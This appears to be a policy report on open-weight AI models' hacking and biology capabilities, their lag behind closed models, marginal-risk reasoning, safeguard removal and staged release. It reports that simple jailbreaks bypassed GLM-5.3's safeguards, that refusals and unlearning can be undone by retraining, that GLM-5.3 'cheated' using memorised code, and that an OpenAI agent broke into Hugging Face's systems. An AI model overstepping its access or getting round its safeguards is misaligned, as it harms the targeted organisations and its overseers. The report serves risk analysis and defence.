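Z.AI's next model seems to have closed much of this gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on August 14, Z.AI said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

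Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, compared GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, because both can build complete exploits without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). But the two models may not be equally good at it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October study for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of hacking tests. Counting back that far from the planned release of the weights in late August gives a date around February, two months before Mythos Preview.

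The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multistage attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This probably makes the model look better at finding flaws than it is. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by noticing the change, but a real flaw is usually in the remembered version too, so this method wouldn't find it. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code this way, so the effect on the measured lag between open and closed models is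 unclear.

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Open-weight models had largely made the April jump by November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. It treats Mythos 5 as the closed frontier of June 2026, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports the scores. K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, at about $42 per success, and Mythos 5 completed it in two. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version,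 while Mythos 5 came close but did not succeed. Neither model succeeded on the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined hacking score | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
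| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | Best closed model at the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's newer networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

K3.1 Pro's result gives no sign of an extra lag on long attacks, but it comes from only ten attempts. Three of them succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Across the whole table, the lag is roughly four to seven months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of late 2026 at some point in 2027.

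### Ability and access

CAISI switched off the closed models' filters for these comparisons to measure their full ability. The lag is therefore based on what the models can do, which for closed models is more than the public can get from them. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, and in June the US government ordered the company to exclude foreign nationals. For most people, K3.1 Pro was the first model of that ability they could use, and it refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

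GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI openly stated a criminal purpose, but it never refused to build exploits when CAISI stated no such purpose. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the technique, but never got past those of the Claude models they tested. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, and more elaborate techniques might have worked on Claude.

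None of AISI's networks had people defending them, so a success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, as a determined attacker might. A model can do harm without matching the frontier models, since many of the real attackers of autumn 2026 managed with older DeepSeek models.

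### Biology

Biology has no equivalent of The Last Ones. Researchers can ask a model questions about dangerous organisms, but a good answer doesn't show that someone who reads it could do the laboratory work.

In a 2023 exercise described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models...*, Gopal and colleagues asked participants to find out how to obtain a pandemic virus using two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one of them without its safeguards. The ordinary version mostly refused to help. The other gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. But the study had no comparison group with only a search engine, so it couldn't show how much the model added to what was already on the internet. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because Llama 2 was very weak by current standards.

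OpenAI made a more careful attempt before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated a malicious expert by further training the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and, separately, at hacking. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" threshold for both dangers. It might have been slightly more capable at biology than existing open-weight models, but not substantially so. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

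This is a better test than asking the released model whether it will help, because refusals can be removed without removing the ability. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and its conclusion depended on the models available that summer. A result below o3 was reassuring only because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the threshold. A developer who repeated the test with a model as strong as K3.1 Pro would learn much less from a comparison with o3.

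Open-weight models now have most of the scientific knowledge that such tests measure. CAISI tested models on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI checked whether these answers were detailed, but not whether they were correct.

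*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on laboratory work, from a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group used AI models and the internet, and the other used only the internet, while they attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the other group (about 7%) completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling caused by AI. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6).

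The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a modest benefit, and it doesn't cover people with laboratory training. The models it tested are also now old. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out after the trial's models, and open-weight models have improved since. Nobody has published a comparable trial with a model of K3.1 Pro's strength, so there is no good estimate of how far open-weight models lag in the biological help that would matter most.

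### Marginal risk

The novice trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and the 2023 exercise lacked that comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that every assessment of open-weight models needs one. They ask about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools:

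marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Marginal here means added, not small. Their framework has six steps. The last column applies them to K3.1 Pro and attacks on company networks.

| Step | Question | K3.1 Pro and company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what, and with what resources? | A criminal with little skill breaks into a small company |
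| Existing risk | How much of this would happen anyway? | Criminals already do it, some with older or closed models |
| Existing defences | What already prevents it? | Software updates, monitoring and spare copies of data |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What does the release add? | Three successes in ten tries on a simulated network, with no count of extra real attacks |
| Ease of defence | Can people defend against whatever is new? | Often, by fixing familiar weaknesses, though many companies are slow |
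| Uncertainty | Which assumptions could be wrong? | The simulated network had no human defenders |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was insufficient to say how much risk open models added. Many studies had shown only that a model could produce something harmful. A model that writes a good phishing email, for example, adds little risk if spam filters stop the email.

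The framework is useful because it separates a frightening demonstration from a reason to withhold a model. It also shows why K3.1 Pro shouldn't be dismissed just because Mythos 5 could already do the same things in June. Most attackers could not use Mythos 5, so for them the right comparison is with GLM-5.3 or a closed model whose safeguards they could get past.

### When small additions add up

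A common objection to the marginal-risk test is that each release can add little risk over the one before it while the total grows large. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the number of successful attacks by 10%, and developers accept any increase under 15%. They would approve every release, and after twelve releases there would be about 3.1 times as many successful attacks as at the start (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1).

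The 2026 tests partly support this reply. In June, the best open-weight model stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones. In July, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten tries. By early November, K3.1 Pro was finishing attacks on networks with stronger security. Each release might have looked acceptable compared with the one before, but together they took open-weight models from partial attacks to complete ones in less than five months. OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss has the same weakness. If a developer can release a model because it adds little to existing open-weight models, the next developer can count gpt-oss among those models and make the same argument.

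Marginal risk can also understate the harm from similar models. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and criminals use them for 100 attacks they couldn't otherwise have carried out. If either company had not released its model, the criminals would have used the other's for the same 100 attacks. The marginal risk of each release is therefore zero, although the two together enabled all 100. Commey's formula discounts a release by the chance that attackers would soon have found a substitute, so it has this problem whenever the substitute is another company's open-weight model.

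Marginal risk is still a reasonable question for one company acting alone. If a rival is about to release an equivalent model, holding back prevents very little harm and gives up whatever benefits the company's own model would have had. But a government that could influence both companies, or a group of developers willing to agree on a common rule, should look at the combined effect of their releases. One way is to compare the present with a fixed date, such as the start of 2025, as well as with last month. This takes care, because closed models, hacking software and defences have also changed since then, so open weights didn't cause all of the difference.

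The benefits of open-weight models can also accumulate. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company turned to GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital can't keep up with a ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week. Delangue's argument works best for organisations like Hugging Face, whose engineers can start using a new model during an attack. A hospital with a small computing staff faces new attackers at once but isn't protected by new defences until somebody installs them.

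## Can weights be released without the dangerous abilities?

A developer could avoid much of this trade-off by publishing a model that kept its useful abilities but lacked the dangerous ones. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't remove those abilities, and people who have the weights can undo the refusals with further training. Researchers have therefore looked for protections that keep working after release, and some developers have changed how and when they publish.

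Any such measure delays misuse only until somebody undoes it or somebody else publishes an equally capable model without it:

delay = time to undo the measure, or time until an unprotected equivalent appears, whichever is shorter

If a safeguard would take five years to break, but a rival publishes a similar model without it next month, the safeguard delays misuse by a month. Legitimate users have to put up with any drawbacks of the safeguard for as long as they use the protected model.

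### Leaving out dangerous biology

A model might not learn a subject that is left out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without risky biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter has two steps. A program first searches every document for words from a list drawn from papers on risky biology, and passes the roughly 92% of documents that contain fewer than two of them. A small language model then tries to separate risky biology from ordinary biology in the rest. This second step took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers used only the word list for the first 500 billion tokens and dropped every document it flagged, so they must have lost a lot of harmless science.

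The researchers measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions on facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

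The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subjects. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred.

The failed attack needed only two chips for 17 hours, which would cost about $70 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for a rented chip. A determined attacker could easily afford to train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. The collection they used was part of a project that cost over $200,000, and a dangerous collection might take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. That would stop most lone extremists, but probably not a state. The expense would no longer protect anyone once a single group paid it and posted the altered model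 online.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. The researchers point out that a person with the same tool could read the text without a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a strong model might explain papers that a beginner couldn't follow. The team reduced the problem by adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics. But no combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

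This weakness also makes filtering cheaper for legitimate users. A vaccine researcher who needs the missing knowledge can give the model the relevant papers.

It is unclear how well the results apply to today's best models. O'Brien's team used small models and tested them on facts, not on planning laboratory work. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that a more capable model might work out what the filter removed. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Removing toxic text from training data hasn't reliably produced models that resist later training to be toxic, perhaps because a model doesn't need rare knowledge to be offensive.

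### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Hacking ability may be harder to remove from a model than dangerous biological knowledge. Thinking Machines argues that much of that knowledge consists of experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents. But a model that can find and fix a fault in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit it.

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities by leaving cyberattack material out of its training, so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available models can do, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot also trained a version with that material included and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

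| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cut | 90.5% |

The uncut version scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor, K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. The removal looks more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack required five such tasks in a row, the chance of completing it would fall from 61% to 35%. K3's chance would be under 0.5%, though, so the released model would still be far more capable than K3.

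Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the rest of the training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes this as a much larger round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, with heavy emphasis on programming. That fits the idea that hacking ability largely follows from general coding skill.

There are two other possible explanations. K3.1 Pro was built from K3, so the removal couldn't affect what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot may also have missed some material useful for hacking, since debugging and attacking are hard to tell apart. The experiment shows that a late, partial removal does little, but not how a model would perform if its developer had filtered out hacking from the start.

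Axios reports that Z.AI specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so the model may not be the cleaner example it first seems. Z.AI's download page, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during later training. Its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The company may still have been surprised by how far the ability went.

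Removing hacking ability from K3.1 Pro doesn't seem to have hurt ordinary programmers much. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, though it might have scored higher without the removal. Security teams that test their own systems lost more, because they wanted the same hacking skills as attackers. Removing the remaining hacking ability might make the model worse at programming, which few customers would accept.

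Moonshot's scores rose by about 19 points a month between K3 in July and the uncut K3.1 Pro in October. At that pace, 9.5 points is about two weeks of progress, or somewhat more if progress slows as scores approach 100%. The removal may not have delayed attackers at all, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already available and scored higher on Moonshot's test. It did achieve Moonshot's stated aim of not setting a new open-weight record on that test. If DeepSeek and Z.AI made similar cuts, attackers would have to wait longer.

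### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also try to protect a model after it has learned something dangerous. Some methods simulate attacks during training and adjust the model until its safeguards survive them. Others, known as unlearning, try to erase the knowledge.

Neither approach has held up well. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that very little further training, even on unrelated text, can bring it back. Some methods also make the model less fluent or worse at harmless tasks. Early claims of success are unreliable because researchers can test only the attacks they think of, and an attacker needs just one they missed.

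People want open-weight models partly because they can retrain them. A safeguard that blocked all further training would remove this benefit, so safeguards have to block harmful changes and allow useful ones. Even ordinary retraining can weaken safeguards by accident.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel think it is far too early to dismiss these methods and want developers to invest more in them. That seems right for research, but a company deciding whether to release a model this year shouldn't rely on them. They probably delay a skilled attacker by days rather than months, and everyone else can then download the modified model.

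A newer idea is to keep a dangerous skill in a separate part of the model from the start of training, and leave that part out of the public download. Vetted users could still get the full model. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have shown this only at small scale. They also describe proposals to encrypt weights so that a model runs only with authorisation. Encryption would restore some control but remove much of the independence that attracts businesses to open weights.

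### Testing before release

A developer that can't remove a dangerous ability can still test how serious it is before releasing the weights. Before releasing its Inkling models in 2026, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions that complied with harmful requests, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The compliant versions were no better at dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking than open-weight models already available, so the company published the weights.

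Such testing makes legitimate users wait briefly. It delays misuse only if the developer would actually withhold a model that failed. Rivals may also skip it. Petropoulos and colleagues write that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations.

Tse and colleagues propose more testing for stronger models. A model that surpassed the best closed models in a dangerous field would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far below them would need only simple checks. This would spare small developers most of the expense. They also want developers to retest when they change the training data, methods or tools, because earlier results may no longer apply.

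### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 and let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings during that time. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works with Z.AI, said that to their knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher and reports that the company added protections by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks.

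Screening and monitoring protect only Z.AI's own service. Z.AI acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, concluded that Z.AI released the model without meaningful safeguards.

The main benefit was therefore time for defenders. AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so two more weeks added roughly a tenth to that gap. Security partners can find many flaws in that time. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 serious ones. But getting everyone to install the fixes takes longer than finding the flaws.

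Still, few legitimate users suffer much from waiting two weeks, and they lose nothing permanently. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the companies' most capable hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. A registration rule can delay misuse for much longer, but it also shuts out legitimate users who can't or won't register.

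Delaying GLM-5.3 longer would have helped only until a rival published an equivalent model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in early November, so holding GLM-5.3 back beyond then would probably have gained little. Z.AI therefore gave up a possible benefit of about two months, or less if DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already good enough for most attackers.

### Opening access in stages

Thinking Machines proposes widening access step by step and stopping if the evidence gets worse. The steps differ in what users can do and how much control the developer keeps.

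| Access | What it allows | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Early use by chosen defenders | Finding and fixing flaws before attackers have the model | Choose users, monitor them and end access |
| Monitored public service | General use, which also shows how people try to misuse the model | Monitor, filter and ban |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's computers | Adapting the model to a particular job | Monitor, filter and ban |
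| Internal access for vetted researchers | Studying how the model works and how its safeguards fail | Choose researchers and set conditions |
| Public weights | Private use, free modification and permanent copies | Very little |

Fine-tuning on the developer's computers is a useful compromise for a security team that wants to adapt a model for defence. It is riskier than offering only a chatbot, because a user can train the model to misbehave, but the provider can still cut that user off. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, says this approach captures most of the benefits of openness. This overstates the benefits for users who must keep data on their own machines or want to be sure they can keep using the model.

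Vetting fails if approved users pass the weights on, as happened with LLaMA. Vetted access can last much longer if the weights stay on the developer's machines. Someone still has to decide who qualifies, and a well-known security company is likely to qualify more easily than an independent researcher in a poor country.

Thinking Machines hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage. Without a rule for this, a company could stay at the monitored stage indefinitely because that was profitable, or publish the weights early because a rival had.

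### The 2026 risk management framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that is meant to supply more of these rules. It covers a model's whole life in six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results, reducing the risks, and governing the process. The evaluation puts each model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
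|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if other people alter the model | Publishes the weights with normal documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with added protection | Restricts access or opens it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable danger | Suspends or postpones the release |

The judgement depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once modified, and how well society can withstand the harm. The framework sets a lower threshold for danger for an open-weight model than for a closed one with the same abilities, because the developer can't intervene after release. Under the framework, developers should also check whether releases that were each acceptable have together created too much risk.

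This is a sensible way to organise a decision, but it leaves the hardest part to the developer, who must weigh the four factors without a formula. The authors accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company eager to publish could place a model in the green zone that a more cautious company would place in the yellow. Özcan and Petropoulos, who also favour tiers, want shared standards for this reason.

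A model in the yellow zone is tolerable only while its protections work, and the framework says that current safeguards often fail after a little retraining. Publishing the weights would therefore remove the condition that made the model tolerable. Z.AI, a co-author of the framework, eventually published GLM-5.3 in full, and the framework presents that release as an example of staged access. The two weeks of controlled testing beforehand could justify the release only if they showed that the altered model was safe enough, or if defenders had used the time to make themselves much harder to attack.

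Society's resilience is one of the framework's four factors, so a yellow model can become green without any change to its weights if banks, hospitals and software companies strengthen their defences.

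## What can defenders do before a capability becomes freely available?

Banks, hospitals and software companies need time to strengthen their defences, and the lag between closed and open-weight models gives them some. Pilz and colleagues call this preparation time the critical period.

### Ideas for using the lag

In 2023, Pilz and colleagues advised the companies with the strongest models to use them for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. Even if an attacker's model is nearly as good, a leading company can run many more copies of its own. But the plan could fail if attackers have a natural advantage in the field or the companies' lead is too small. Defensive systems might also need permission to act inside sensitive networks, and protecting people from manipulation could mean reading their private messages. Companies may not build such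 defences unless a government pays for them.

A forum post from the time of Llama 2, *Thoughts on open source AI*, turned this idea into a rule for releasing models. Someone who finds a security flaw usually tells the affected company, allows a fixed time for repairs, such as 90 days, and then publishes. Under the proposed rule, evaluators would identify and disclose any new harm a model makes possible, and the developer could publish the weights once society was able to withstand that harm. The best closed models would help detect attacks. The developer couldn't set a deadline, so a model would stay private if society had no possible defence against the harm.

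The writer only about half endorsed this plan, mainly because evaluators might miss dangers that millions of users would later find. One commenter expected the plan to amount to a ban, since nobody else would have much incentive to strengthen their systems or certify that they were ready. The writer imagined open models staying two years behind, but AISI estimates the lag for hacking at four to seven months, which leaves much less time to put a strong defensive model everywhere it's needed.

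In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the interval before a capability becomes freely available an "adaptation buffer". She was arguing against trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. A given ability gets cheaper every year, so restricting it requires watching more and more people. If each new nuclear weapon needed less uranium than the last, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

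Toner would rather use the delay to help society adapt to AI, and much of that work doesn't require AI. Governments could help operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Toner also supports short delays before release and better forecasts of dangerous abilities, because both give society more time to adapt. The strategy could still fail if several threats arrived together, or if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Artex did something like this in 2026, when better software made older DeepSeek models more useful to attackers.

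### What has to go right

Preparation succeeds only if somebody notices the danger early, defenders get access to the ability before attackers do, a fix exists, and people install it before the lag ends. In days,

time to spare = lag − (time to notice + time to get access + time to make the fix + time to install it)

One slow stage can use up all the time saved in the others. Software security is the best place to test these conditions because many of the dates are public.

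### Firefox and the patch gap

Firefox did very well on the first three conditions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in February 2026, more than all sources had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that a single April release fixed 271 flaws. Mozilla says an elite human researcher could have found any of them, but not nearly so fast.

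Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, though Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an attacker would have needed to combine some of them with other flaws to take over a computer. At least one had escaped automated testing for years. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed, provided that defenders can make patches and get them to users quickly.

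A fix that Mozilla has published but not yet shipped can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* puts the median time between publishing a Firefox fix and shipping it to users at 19 days. Exploiting this interval, called the patch gap, used to take expertise that few people had.

Epoch AI's $1,000 attacks with GLM-5.3 showed that an open-weight model can now build working exploits from published security fixes. The attacks succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the fastest attack took 12 hours and none took more than 48. An attacker could have read files from someone's computer just by getting them to visit a malicious page.

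A criminal starting from nothing would have paid far more than $1,000. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. Their attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after they reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost around another $100,000 and failed. But once one person has built the tools, others can reuse them, as happened with Artex.

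Keeping source code secret doesn't fully prevent attackers from using AI to turn patches into attacks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and the model built complete attacks from eight of them. Nobody at Epoch AI has tried this with an open-weight model, but Ament and colleagues expect the threat to grow.

Developers can at least shorten the time between making a fix public and shipping it to users. If a fix ships 19 days after it becomes public and an attacker needs two days to develop an exploit, users are exposed for 17 days. If every fix went out in the next weekly update, they would be exposed for at most five. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, though some fixes may miss the next release. Ament and colleagues also advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is awkward for open-source projects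 that work in public.

### The PHP emergency

The security team for PHP, a programming language that runs around 70% of websites, had trouble much earlier in the process. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a developer found the first signs of a serious memory fault in 2024. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, so the team repeatedly started and stopped work. The Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure". *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time.

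AI made it hard to put off dealing with the danger. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported flaws with the same root cause, and Calif's report showed that an attacker could use the fault to run code on a server. The repair took 71 days. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that it changed about 200 files and that Calif worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release. Then their reference numbers began circulating online, Calif accidentally published a video of its working attack, and another company released software that already contained the fix. PHP's developers published the patches on October 21, and website operators around the world took services offline while they updated. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that this downtime doesn't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

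Accounts of the damage differ. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the attack in early November as ravaging servers. A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did. That is hard to prove, since a careful attacker would have kept any earlier discovery secret.

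Preparation probably succeeded in PHP's case, but narrowly. Patches were available within about a day of the leak, and they wouldn't have been if the leak had come in September. But Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, a strong hacking model, in late August, nearly eight weeks before PHP had a public fix. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 could have found the fault unaided.

On November 19, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes a flaw that became public two days after the October release. For about four weeks, attackers could read about the flaw while users had no official patch.

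AI also gives such teams more reports to review. Between July and October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every flaw it published. AI helps sort these reports, but a person still makes every decision.

### Four months or seven?

We can build a rough timeline from these cases. Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability on day 0, and selected defenders need 30 days to get access to the model and use it to find a particular flaw. If the flaw is in PHP, the repair takes 71 days, as it did in 2026, and is ready on day 101. If it is in Firefox, the fix takes 14 days to write and the median 19 days to release, so users can install it from day 63. The 30 and 14 days are guesses, as are the installation times in the table.

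An open-weight model then gains the same ability on day 122 if the lag is four months, or day 213 if it is seven.

| Who installs the fix | Time to install | Protected on | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox user with automatic updates | 7 days | Day 70 | 52 days to spare | 143 days to spare |
| Well-run website using PHP | 2 days | Day 103 | 19 days to spare | 110 days to spare |
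| Company that updates PHP slowly | 90 days | Day 191 | 69 days late | 22 days to spare |
| Owner of equipment that is hard to update | 365 days | Day 466 | 344 days late | 253 days late |

Three extra months of lag help the slow company most. The Firefox user is safe either way, and the owner of the old equipment needs something other than a patch, such as disconnecting it from the internet. Any delay in noticing the danger reduces the time to spare by the same amount. If PHP's developers had lost another month to disagreement, even the well-run website would have been 11 days late under a four-month lag.

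The table also assumes that defenders can handle everything they find. Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), a news digest, reported in late May that developers had patched fewer than 1% of them. The programme was less than two months old then, so the share must have risen since, but finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. In September, the programmer jyn argued in *a year to fix security* that defenders were running out of time and that the hard part left was deploying the fixes.

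Defenders can use a head start to fix old flaws, but it doesn't protect those who are slow to install updates against new flaws. Once open-weight models can turn a patch into an attack within two days, a company that takes 90 days to install patches may be exposed for 88 days after each important patch. The company needs to update faster, however long open-weight models take to match the next capability.

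### Defenders who have to wait for open weights

The timeline applies to defenders who get early access, and most don't. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations. A software project outside the programme benefits if a member happens to find and report its flaws. Otherwise, it may have to wait for an open-weight model with a similar ability, which criminals would get on the same day.

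Open-weight models are still valuable to these defenders. A team can run one on private code without sending it to another company, and no provider's filter will wrongly flag the team's work as an attack. Hugging Face had that problem with filters when it turned to GLM-5.2. The security company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, accept that its abilities also help defenders.

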